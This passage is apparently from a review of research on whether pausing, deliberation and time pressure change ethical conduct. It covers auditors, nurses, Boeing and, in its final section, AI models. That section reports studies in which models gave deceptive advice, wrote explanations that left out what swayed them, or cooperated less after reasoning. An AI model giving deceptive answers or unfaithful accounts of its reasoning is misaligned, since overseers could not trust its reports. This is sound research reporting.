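In the first experiment, with 1,986 people, just seeing the questions had no effect on ethical choices. In the second, some of the 1,322 participants had to write or select explicit answers. When they had to answer, people who cared a great deal about being moral made marginally more ethical choices, but those who cared little made significantly fewer.

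Baader and colleagues attribute the harm to motivated reasoning, in which people look for an answer that suits them. A sales manager who wants to hide a defect can answer the reputation question with "No, because nobody will find out" and feel that he has passed an ethics check. A question about what the customer would want to know would be harder to answer so conveniently, though the experiments do not show that it would work better.

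The researchers measured how much people valued being moral but could not assign it at random. People who valued it less may also have differed in age, trust in companies or patience with the task, and any of these could explain why the questions backfired. The results still give reason to doubt that prompts are harmless.

### Mindfulness

Mindfulness is attention to one's present experience, which people often train by meditating on the breath. *In the Moment* (Ruedy and Schweitzer, 2010) starts from the idea that many unethical decisions come from a lack of awareness. If so, mindful people should be more likely to notice an ethical problem before they act.

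In one study, people who scored higher on a mindfulness questionnaire said they were more likely to act ethically and cared more about upholding ethical standards. These answers are weak evidence of how people behave, because someone who likes to give a good impression may claim to be both attentive and honest.

The second study measured cheating. Participants solved anagrams and marked their own work, while a hidden layer of copying paper recorded their original answers. Among those who cheated, the more mindful ones cheated less, but this doesn't show that mindful people were less likely to cheat at all. The finding is also a correlation, and more conscientious people might be both more mindful and less willing to add many false answers. The task didn't test whether people recognise an ethical problem, since anyone who writes in an answer after seeing the solution knows they are cheating.

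Shapiro, Jazaieri and Goldin (2012) followed a small group of adults through a course in mindfulness-based stress reduction, a standard programme of meditation classes. Two months after the course ended, the participants' moral reasoning and ethical decision-making had improved. The study had no randomised control group, so they may have improved because they took the same tests again, or because people who volunteer for a meditation course are already trying to change.

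Randomised experiments are less favourable to mindfulness. In *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation*, Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal (2022) found that meditating on the breath reduced people's guilt in situations that normally cause it, and made them less willing to make amends to those they had harmed. The calm that helps a person stop brooding can also weaken guilt that would have led them to apologise.

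In the same research, loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct warm wishes towards themselves and others, made people more willing to make amends than breathing meditation did. Poulin and colleagues (2021) found that a short mindfulness exercise made people who see themselves as independent less likely to volunteer for a charity, and people who define themselves through their relationships more likely to do so.

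These experiments contradict the simple claim that greater awareness of the present moment makes people behave better, but they don't show that meditation makes people lie or steal. They used brief sessions, often with beginners, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of practice within a tradition that also teaches ethics. In a meta-analysis of randomised trials, Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) found that meditation increased compassion only when a co-author of the study had taught it, or when the control group had done nothing comparable. Enthusiastic teachers and participants' expectations may therefore account for some of the benefits.

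### Pauses in everyday use

Gunia and his co-authors told SmartBrief that company computers could delay decisions above a certain sum and remind people of the organisation's values in the meantime. Bilancini and colleagues' results suggest that the reminder would matter more than the delay. No trial appears to have tested such a system on real misconduct, but other enforced pauses have been in use for decades.

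Consumer cooling-off rules let buyers change their minds. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission gives people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home from a visiting salesperson, which protects them from pressure and regret. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses about such rights in 2014, he found that buyers rarely used them. Even frequent cancellations would only show whether people regretted a purchase, not whether waiting makes anyone more ethical.

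Shorter delays can cool anger. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that fewer than 20% of people accepted low offers in the Ultimatum Game at once, but 60–80% accepted after a delay of about ten minutes. This is an improvement if people first reacted out of spite, but not if the delay weakened a justified refusal to tolerate unfair treatment.

Among enforced pauses, waiting periods for handgun purchases have the clearest evidence of an effect on a serious wrong. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared American states over time as their laws changed, and estimated that a wait of a few days reduces gun homicides by about 17%. States do not adopt such laws at random, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. The wait may also work without any deliberation, simply by keeping an angry buyer from getting a gun for a few days.

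In surgery, a time-out is a short pause before the first incision, when the team confirms aloud the patient, the operation and the body part. The World Health Organization included it in a longer safety checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a smaller drop in deaths across 101 Ontario hospitals, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which chance could explain. In a Norwegian trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist and found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

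The results may conflict because staff differed in how seriously they used the checklist. A team can tick every box without paying attention. All three studies measured harm to patients, and none measured ethical conduct, such as whether a nurse challenged a drunk surgeon. There is therefore much better evidence on whether checklists prevent mistakes than on whether they prevent wrongdoing.

### Which step a pause can change

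Unlike a simple wait, a time-out directs attention to particular facts. Suppose that 100 clerks each receive an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. Forty notice something odd and half of those report it, so the company gets 20 reports. If an enforced one-day wait raises that share to 80%, the company gets 32 reports, but the 60 clerks who noticed nothing still pay the invoice a day later.

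A checklist that tells clerks to look up the supplier's address might instead make 80 of them notice. If still only half of those who notice report it, the company gets 40 reports. With both the checklist and the pause, it would get 64. These invented figures show why a pause can have little effect when most people have not recognised the problem. The contemplation experiments could not reveal this weakness because the researchers had told every participant what they stood to gain and who would lose.

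| Intervention | Step it could affect | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wait | Choosing, among people who have already noticed | Giving, cheating and unfair choices |
| Writing a reason | Judging and choosing | Sharing money |
| Talking to a peer | Noticing, if the peer raises the problem; judging and choosing | Lying and unfair choices |
| Questions in a code of conduct | Noticing and judging | Ethical choices in workplace stories |
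| Mindfulness | Noticing, in theory; choosing whether to make amends | Self-reports, cheating, guilt and making amends |
| Surgical time-out or checklist | Noticing the listed problems; acting, by giving staff a moment to speak | Deaths and complications |
| Consumer cooling-off rule | Reversing a choice already made | Cancellations |
| Handgun waiting period | Choosing and acting | Homicides |

A prompt helps people notice only what its author thought to include, and people who concentrate on a list may miss whatever is not on it, much as people counting basketball passes missed the gorilla. An open question, such as "Does anyone have a concern?", covers more but gives people less idea of where to look.

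Pauses can also do harm at the last step, between choosing and acting. A nurse who has decided to report a false chart may lose her nerve during a compulsory day of reflection, or start a run of night shifts and forget. When someone needs help at once, as the man in the Princeton alley seemed to, a person who waits to think fails to give that help.

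## Deadlines and time budgets in professional work

Some professionals have no time to pause because their employer has already allotted every hour of their day. Auditing is the best-measured example. Audit firms plan jobs hour by hour, and since the 1970s researchers have asked auditors what they do when the planned hours run out.

Auditors check a company's accounts so that investors and lenders can rely on them. The audit firm draws up a list of tests, such as counting stock or tracing a sample of invoices to payments, and staff sign off each test when they finish it. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) explains that staff time is an audit firm's main cost and is easy to count, while the quality of an audit is very hard to measure.

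Time budget pressure arises when a firm allots a job fewer hours than it needs. *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure* (Margheim, Kelley and Pattison, 2005) studies it alongside time deadline pressure, which arises when the finishing date is too close. An auditor who has three weeks to do a 40-hour job can be under budget pressure without deadline pressure if the firm has allotted fewer than 40 hours. Unlike someone who has eight seconds to report a die roll, she has plenty of time to consider whether to cut corners.

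### Untested steps and hidden hours

An auditor commits premature sign-off when she marks a required test as complete without doing the work, covering it with another test, or noting the omission. The firm then vouches for accounts that nobody has fully checked.

An auditor under-reports her hours when she charges a job less time than she spent on it. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, auditors hid 5.4 hours for every 100 they charged correctly. They worked more than half of the hidden hours in their own time, recorded most of the rest under non-billable codes, and charged a few to other clients. The audit tests still get done, and some auditors consider the practice acceptable, but the firm uses the false time sheets to plan the next audit.

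Suppose a firm allots 40 hours to a job that takes 50. The auditor does all the work but records only 40 hours. A year later, the planner uses that time sheet to allot 40 hours again, and the partner quotes the client a fee based on 40. The next auditor also needs 50 hours, but her predecessor appears to have finished in 40. She can either leave ten hours off her time sheet too or seem to need 25% more time than he did.

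If the first auditor had recorded all 50 hours, the firm might have lost money that year, but it could then have raised the budget, charged the client more or dropped some tests. Premature sign-off also conceals the problem. An auditor who stops after 40 hours and signs off the remaining tests without doing them keeps an accurate time sheet, but the file makes it look as if 40 hours were enough for the whole job.

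Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues describe this cycle in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (2002) and add that planners may cut hours further to increase efficiency or because clients want lower fees. If the firm cut the budget by 5% each year, it would allow 38 hours in the second year and about 36 in the third, and the hidden hours would rise from 10 to 12 and then to about 14.

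The cycle can continue without anyone thinking hastily, because hiding hours makes an auditor look efficient and leaves much of the burden to next year's team. The pressure doesn't have to keep growing, however. Hidden hours in large Irish firms were about half as common in Pierce and Sweeney's 1999 survey as in an earlier one, although the 1999 survey also included junior staff.

### What auditors admit

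Kelley and Margheim (1990) surveyed auditors in the United States. In *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed audit seniors at three large firms in Ireland. Seniors run the daily work of an audit. In *Auditors' time pressure*, Svanberg and Öhman (2013) studied more experienced auditors in Sweden.

| Survey | Respondents | Acts that could weaken an audit | Hidden hours |
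|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Margheim | 88, United States | 54% had committed at least one of five | 3.2 per 100 correctly charged |
| Otley and Pierce | 260, Ireland | 60% had signed off an untested step | 10.9 per 100 |
| Pierce and Sweeney | 130, Ireland | 72% had signed off an untested step | 5.4 per 100 |
| Svanberg and Öhman | 332, Sweden | Average frequency 2.0, where 1 is never and 5 almost always | Average frequency 2.2 on the same scale |

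The rates at which auditors sign off untested steps vary too much to give one figure for the profession. Pierce and Sweeney cite a US study in which 25% of auditors had signed off an untested step at some point, and a French one in which 8% had. Arnold and colleagues cite another US study in which 78% admitted doing so within the past year.

Auditors probably admit to less than they do. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 24% said they signed off untested steps at least sometimes, but 60% said that auditors in general did. For underreporting hours, the figures were 39% and 84%. Only 41% of those invited replied. The survey was anonymous, but a partner in each office had sent an email urging them to respond, which may have made some respondents cautious.

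The higher figures are not reliable estimates either. If one member of a team of five signs off untested steps and the other four know, 80% of the team can report having seen it, although only 20% did it. Pierce and Sweeney also suggest that auditors may overestimate how often their colleagues cut corners, and feel pressure to do the same.

Recent surveys are no larger. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* surveyed 145 auditors at Britain's four largest firms, who tended to agree both that they should not hide hours and that they knowingly did so when budgets were tight. Samagaio, Francisco and colleagues (2025) studied time pressure and ethical culture with 96 respondents.

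Regulators see some effects of time pressure but can seldom identify it as the cause. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports better inspection results from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. Its staff had found too little supporting evidence in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. An inspector who finds a test missing cannot tell from that alone whether the auditor was rushed, careless or badly trained.

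Australia's corporate regulator examined 558 complaints about audits at the four largest firms and found that 35 raised questions about the conduct of an audit or the misuse of client information, according to The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026). The most common concern was work that staff had falsified, documented inaccurately or recorded without adequate evidence. Some complaints alleged that employees were told to ignore or conceal problems, which would be misconduct however much time they had. Complaints are not a random sample of audits, so these figures do not show how common such conduct is.

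### Whether tight budgets cause the lapses

In *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), Otley and Pierce found that lapses were much more frequent when auditors saw their budgets as nearly unattainable. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006) found that premature sign-off rose with pressure up to a point and then fell, perhaps because auditors stop pretending to meet a budget that everybody knows is impossible. In both studies, auditors who cut corners may also have described their budgets as tight to excuse themselves.

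Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. They varied the tightness of the budget and the risk that the accounts were wrong, then measured how likely auditors were to accept doubtful evidence or test fewer items than they had selected. Under budget pressure, auditors were less likely to test fewer items when the risk was higher, but no less likely to accept doubtful evidence. Coram and colleagues suggest that auditors may cut corners strategically. An auditor who saves time where an error seems least likely has thought about the choice. However, the auditors were responding to an imagined audit and may act differently in a real one.

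Svanberg and Öhman found that time pressure was associated with unreported hours but not with acts that weaken an audit. Those acts were more common in firms with a weak ethical culture, which they measured with statements about leadership, punishment for unethical conduct and demands for obedience. In their Swedish summary, *Tidspress, etisk kultur och revisionskvalitet* (Öhman and Svanberg, 2013), they conclude that culture matters more to audit quality than time pressure does, at least among experienced auditors.

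Their respondents had 19 years' experience on average, most were managers or partners, and they generally found their budgets fairly easy to meet. Junior staff do much of the testing and may face tighter limits. Firms with a weak ethical culture also tended to put auditors under more pressure, so the two influences are hard to separate. Svanberg and Öhman (2016) found the same pattern for time pressure in another Swedish sample (*The effects of time budget pressure, organisational-professional conflict, and organisational commitment*). But in *Time pressure, training activities and dysfunctional auditor behaviour* (2016), 235 auditors at small Swedish firms reported more lapses when they felt more pressed for time.

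### What auditors notice and what they choose

An auditor who signs for a test she hasn't done normally knows it, but she may not recognise that it is wrong. In *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996), Willett and Page found that newly qualified British accountants took short cuts more often when they thought the firm accepted short cuts or when the work seemed unimportant. Baack, Fogliasso and Harris, cited by Arnold and colleagues, argue that repeated small lapses make people less sensitive to ethical issues. If so, an auditor who felt guilty about hiding hours in her first year may consider it routine by her third.

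Auditors also seem to choose lapses that carry lighter penalties. In McNair's 1991 study of 150 staff accountants, 63% admitted under-reporting hours, for which firms imposed no penalty. Sixty per cent had accepted a weak explanation from a client, which could lead to a reprimand, and 21% had signed off an untested step, which could lead to dismissal. Auditors may have avoided premature sign-off because of the penalty or because they thought it was worse, but the figures don't show which.

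Time pressure can also prevent auditors from noticing a problem in the accounts. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, Bowrin and King (2010) found that people were worse at detecting breaches of a company's procedures under time pressure, though the size of the effect depended on the task. An auditor who misses a suspicious invoice this way may honestly sign off on the test, having performed it.

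Auditors who recognise the problem can ask for more time or fewer tests. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, however, only 33% of auditors said they at least sometimes requested and obtained a bigger budget when theirs was too tight, and only 20% obtained a reduction in the work. Otherwise, auditors could overrun openly, work unpaid or cut corners. Overrunning openly was usually the honest choice, but it could damage an auditor's career. For *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* (2006), Sweeney and Pierce interviewed partners and seniors at the largest firms about why staff manipulate their time records. They concluded that firms send staff mixed messages about cost and quality, which lets the firms avoid resolving the conflict between the two.

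### Hand-washing over a hospital shift

Hospital staff can harm patients through momentary lapses. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) used electronic sensors to record whether staff cleaned their hands on entering and leaving patients' rooms. They analysed 13.7 million opportunities for hand cleaning, involving 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals.

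Over a typical 12-hour shift, caregivers' compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points. It fell more when the work was more intense, and was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

These records are better evidence of behaviour than auditors' admissions because they don't rely on self-report. The sensors can miss someone who uses gel from her pocket, but such errors would produce a decline only if they became more common later in the shift. Dai and colleagues drew on the disputed theory of ego depletion, but the result doesn't depend on it. Longer hours can tire people or leave them with a backlog of work, whether or not self-control runs out.

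The sensors cannot show why a caregiver did not clean her hands when she should have. She may have been thinking about a drug dose and forgotten, or remembered but hurried to a patient who was calling for help. If each cleaning takes 25 seconds, 100 of them take over 40 minutes. Late in a busy shift, a nurse may not be able to clean her hands every time and still finish everything else expected of her.

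### Care left undone

Nurses who run out of time have to decide which patients or tasks will wait. Ball, Murrells and colleagues (2014), in *'Care left undone' during nursing shifts*, asked 2,917 nurses in 46 English hospitals what care they had left undone on their last shift for lack of time. Eighty-six per cent named at least one kind.

The tasks nurses most often left undone were comforting or talking to patients (66%), educating patients (52%), and preparing or updating care plans (47%). Only 7% of nurses left pain management undone. This pattern suggests that nurses noticed several needs and put the urgent ones first. But the survey could not count needs that nurses overlooked, because a nurse who never noticed that a patient was frightened would not report failing to comfort him.

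Nurses who looked after more patients left more care undone. Suppose a nurse has eight patients who each need 100 minutes of care during a 12-hour shift. They need 800 minutes, and she has 720 even if she takes no breaks. However carefully she thinks, at least 80 minutes of care will remain undone. She can still choose badly among her patients, but the hospital has made it impossible for her to give them all the care they need. She can handle the shortage honestly by reporting it. If she records care she never gave, she commits a separate wrong and, like the auditor with hidden hours, conceals the shortage by making the ward look adequately staffed.

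Better staffing can help, although most of the evidence concerns patients' health rather than nurses' conduct. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals in Queensland that had to meet new minimum staffing ratios with 28 that did not. Patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by about 11% in the first group and did not fall in the second. The study did not randomly assign the hospitals or measure whether nurses left less care undone.

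### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published an investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

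The committee staff found that competition from Airbus had put Boeing under great financial pressure. Boeing responded by trying to cut costs, keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing production. The staff identified several cases in which these aims jeopardised passengers' safety. They also blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and inadequate oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

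Some people at Boeing noticed signs of danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing did not give this finding to the FAA. In 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But people can notice a technical weakness without recognising that passengers may die because of it. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would react within seconds, so some may sincerely have considered the risk acceptable.

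In 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It postponed the correction until 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the defect until after the first crash. Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight. But the people responsible knew about the defect and had time to consider it, so haste does not explain why they didn't disclose it earlier.

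Employees who objected had few good options. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned in June 2018 that his staff were exhausted and urged Boeing to halt production, but Boeing kept the line running. He was worried about the quality of assembly, not the design of MCAS. Boeing employees who performed safety checks on the FAA's behalf could refuse to approve something unsafe, but in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

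### Incentives, staffing or haste

Incentives could explain much of this conduct even if everyone were calm and rested. Auditors protect their careers by underreporting their hours, hospitals save money by employing fewer nurses, and Boeing expected to lose sales if the MAX was late. On this view, deadlines lead to wrongdoing mainly because employers punish people for missing them or give them too few colleagues, not because haste impairs their thinking.

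Several findings support this explanation. In an experiment with 200 audit managers and partners, Arnold and colleagues found that a history of missed budgets increased the likelihood of hiding hours but not of premature sign-off. An auditor with such a history has more to lose from another overrun, but not necessarily less time to think. In hospitals, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) found that individual electronic monitoring greatly increased hand-washing. When the monitoring stopped, compliance fell below its original level. Staff had no more time while they were monitored, so many of the earlier omissions must have been avoidable. However, the monitoring may have reminded staff to wash their hands as well as giving them a reason to.

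Fatigue or a growing backlog is a more likely cause of the decline in hand-washing during a single shift than incentives are, since the rules and rewards usually stay the same throughout. Incentives also cannot fully explain why auditors under time pressure miss breaches they are trying to find.

Tight time budgets could harm audits by giving auditors more reason to cheat or by leaving them less time to notice problems. Giving auditors 50 hours instead of 40 would not show which explanation is right, because both predict an improvement. A better experiment would vary the hours and the penalty for an overrun separately. Researchers could randomly give audit teams 40 or 50 hours for the same job and tell half of each group that overruns would not affect their appraisals. They could also plant a suspicious invoice and ask everyone afterwards, before mentioning it, whether anything had seemed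 wrong.

Suppose that 30% of the teams with 40 hours sign off untested steps when overruns count against them, but only 10% do when overruns carry no penalty. Incentives would then account for most of the false sign-offs. If 40% of the teams with 40 hours missed the invoice whether or not overruns counted against them, compared with 20% of those with 50 hours, the shortage of time would also be causing teams to overlook it. To test whether mental load contributes, the researchers could interrupt some of the 50-hour teams with unrelated questions while they examined the invoices, and give them extra time to make up for the interruptions.

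## Whether longer reasoning changes AI models' ethical choices

Researchers can put one dilemma to the same AI model hundreds of times, with and without room to reason, and no run affects the next. This isn't possible with people, since an auditor given 40 hours for a job and then 50 hours for the same job would remember the first attempt. Testing models this way avoids some of the problems of the human experiments, such as quick and slow deciders being different people, but it introduces others.

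### Fast and slow answers in a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a researcher describes a dilemma, labels two options A and B, and asks for a letter, she can read the probabilities of A and B immediately, which gives a fast answer, or after the model has written intermediate text, which gives a slow one.

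Reasoning before answering can change a model's answer because the model computes each new token from all the text before it, including its own. The probability of an answer after reasoning is its average probability across all the reasoning texts the model might write, weighted by how likely each text is. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of answering a dilemma honestly without reasoning. If its reasoning is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 45%, the overall chance of an honest answer is 70%. Reasoning then increases honesty on average, although it reduces it half the time.

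Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out reasoning before answering, and some have an adjustable reasoning budget. Researchers often call answers given without and with this reasoning "System 1" and "System 2", after a popular account of human thinking. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that they use the comparison only as a metaphor.

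A model's immediate answer differs from a person's hurried one because the model feels no deadline stress and doesn't fumble with a timer. Training also shapes both its immediate answers and those it gives after longer reasoning. A model's immediate verdict on a runaway trolley may reproduce a conclusion that philosophers reached over decades and that appeared in its training text. The verdict would then be more like an experienced nurse's quick recognition of a faked chart than an untrained impulse.

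Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model arrived at its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models' explanations can omit a cue that changed their answers. People's explanations can have the same flaw, but with a model it is tempting to treat the written text as the actual reasoning process.

A token budget may not control how much a model reasons, just as deadlines failed in the cooperation experiments, where most players answered late. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every ceiling, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls. Comparing GPT-5.1's answers across the three ceilings would therefore not show the effect of longer reasoning, because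 the amount of reasoning was nearly the same at each.

### When honesty costs money

In *Think Before You Lie*, the most detailed study of reasoning and honesty, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. The person can either correct the manager and lose a raise or accept the praise. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000. They built one set of dilemmas themselves and added similar penalties for honesty to an existing set.

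The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. In one condition, they measured the probability the model assigned to each of the two options immediately after the dilemma. In the others, they first told the model to deliberate, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length.

Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases, and less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made honesty more likely in every model family, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable model that Google trained to reason, also became more honest with reasoning, but its honesty was almost the same at the low, medium and high reasoning levels.

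Some of the benefit may have come from the request to reason rather than from the reasoning itself. Yuan and colleagues found that telling a model to deliberate could move it towards honesty before it had written any reasoning. Gunia's contemplation experiment had the same ambiguity, since participants may have taken the instruction to think carefully as a hint that the tempting option was wrong.

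Reasoning also weakened the models' tendency to prefer whichever option came last, a bias unrelated to ethics. Reasoning increased honesty most when the deceptive option came last, but it usually increased honesty with the other order too.

The study measured what models advised a person in the dilemma to do, and it offered the models no reward for lying. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture how a model would act under pressure. A model's actions could differ greatly from its advice, since many people who would advise a friend to give back the extra change keep it themselves.

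The paper also contrasts its result with evidence that people become less honest when they have time to deliberate. That evidence comes mainly from Capraro's deception games. The large die-roll replications found no clear effect of time pressure in either direction, so the claim about people is much less certain than the paper suggests.

### Arguments for honesty, or a more stable answer

The obvious explanation for these results is that a model writes out the case for honesty and then follows it. Yuan and colleagues tested this by checking whether the decision could be predicted from the reasoning. They took reasoning texts by the largest Gemma model, half of which ended in honest advice and half in deceptive advice, and cut each one off just before it revealed the decision. The shortened texts still averaged nearly 1,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, given three slightly different prompts, then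 predicted how each text would end.

It predicted about 97% of the honest endings correctly but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Many texts that ended in deceptive advice read like balanced surveys of the pros and cons, and the final decision didn't seem to follow from them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

The 53% detection rate is better than chance, though they describe it as no better. If the rater read 100 texts of each kind, it would label 53 of the deceptive ones "deceptive" but only 3 of the honest ones, so that label would be right about 95% of the time. A rater that was guessing would use the label equally often for both kinds. About half of the deceptive endings were therefore foreseeable, and the rest looked like honest ones.

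Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. In their account, honesty occupies a broad region of a model's possible internal states, while deception occupies a few small regions. The model's state shifts as it writes, and it is more likely to leave a deceptive region than the honest one. On this account, reasoning can make an honest answer more likely even when it contains no persuasive argument.

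To test this, the researchers reworded the dilemma, had the models write their reasoning again from scratch, and added random noise to the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute between input and output. Each change reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because honest answers were more common to begin with. If a model had an 80% chance of answering honestly on every attempt at every dilemma, a second attempt would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones, even without a landscape.

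Two further tests are harder to explain this way. In one, the researchers forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning, using equal numbers of cases that moved from deception to honesty and the reverse. The model stayed with the honest answer for longer stretches, even when it finally chose deception. In the other, they gradually blended the internal states behind pairs of answers. One Gemma model stayed on the same option throughout all 192 blends between two honest answers, compared with 161 of 192 between two deceptive ones. A small Qwen model showed no difference until the researchers added noise, and then only a slight one.

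The dilemmas in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer honest also differed greatly between models. For a typical pair of models, both switched to honesty in only 17% of the dilemmas where at least one did. If reasoning worked by uncovering a good argument in the dilemma, we would expect more overlap. The stability account fits this result better, but it doesn't explain why honesty should be the stable answer. All the models had been trained with rewards for acceptable replies, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether this training made deceptive answers less stable.

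### One model with reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, including trolley cases, harmless taboos, torture and gene editing. Opinion on these is often more divided than on dilemmas about honesty, which usually have an answer that most people would call right. Each model answered every scenario three times in an "instant" setting and three times with light reasoning, and the study used the majority verdict from each setting. It also asked the models to name the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarian or deontological.

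| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and in every model it changed the stated framework more often than the verdict. A framework label is a model's description of itself, and Madur warns against treating it as a reliable sign of how the model reached its answer. The changed labels are therefore weak evidence that the models reached a verdict first and found a reason afterwards, though we might suspect this of a person who gave a new reason for the same conclusion.

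Some of the changes may be noise. Even within one setting, a model's verdict varied across the three attempts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model effectively chose at random between two verdicts on six scenarios, two runs in the same setting would disagree on about three of them. The study didn't compare instant answers with a second batch of instant answers, so its results don't show how much of the 1–9% is due to reasoning.

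The small figure for Claude is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because Claude's reasoning was only 33 tokens, or about two sentences. Qwen used 80 times as many. Gemini's "instant" setting reduced reasoning to its lowest level without turning it off entirely.

Madur found signs that reasoning made models more consistent and brought them closer to one another. Ten of his scenarios came in sets of three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, age or religion. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten sets without reasoning and on one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. No model became less consistent. The effect would be welcome, but the improvement totals only four sets across the models, so it needs a much larger test.

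On the 21 scenarios that divided the models in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 out of 10 to 6.7 with reasoning. But Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them. If some of that disagreement was due to chance, a second run would show more agreement with or without reasoning. Likewise, the models had been unanimous on the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could not rise, and it fell on four.

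The study's only author wrote the scenarios himself, and he is open about most of its limits. Its main result does agree with that of a larger study. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and found only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on. Changing the dilemma mattered more: most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the violation when it spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly or replaced a stranger with a relative.

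### Cooperation in reasoning models

Reasoning seems to have had a much larger effect in games about sharing money. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game from Rand's work on people. GPT-4o contributed to the common pot in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the researchers led it through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

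The steps themselves may explain part of the drop. GPT-4o generated them from the original instructions, and the last step in Li and Shirado's five-step example is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows this chain has been told to be selfish, even though it wrote the instruction itself. A chain that ended by considering the effect on the other players might have had the opposite result.

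Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Contributed, public goods | Share given, Dictator Game |
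|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Every change is toward selfishness, but the first three rows compare separate models, which differ in training as well as in whether they reason. Only the Claude row compares one model in two modes. Its cooperation hardly fell, although it gave away less in the Dictator Game. The large drops in the first two rows may therefore be due more to how the developers trained o1 and Flash Thinking than to the reasoning these models wrote before each choice.

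The results for punishment were less consistent. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models were less willing to pay to punish unfair players, while the DeepSeek and Claude models punished less in one game and more in two others.

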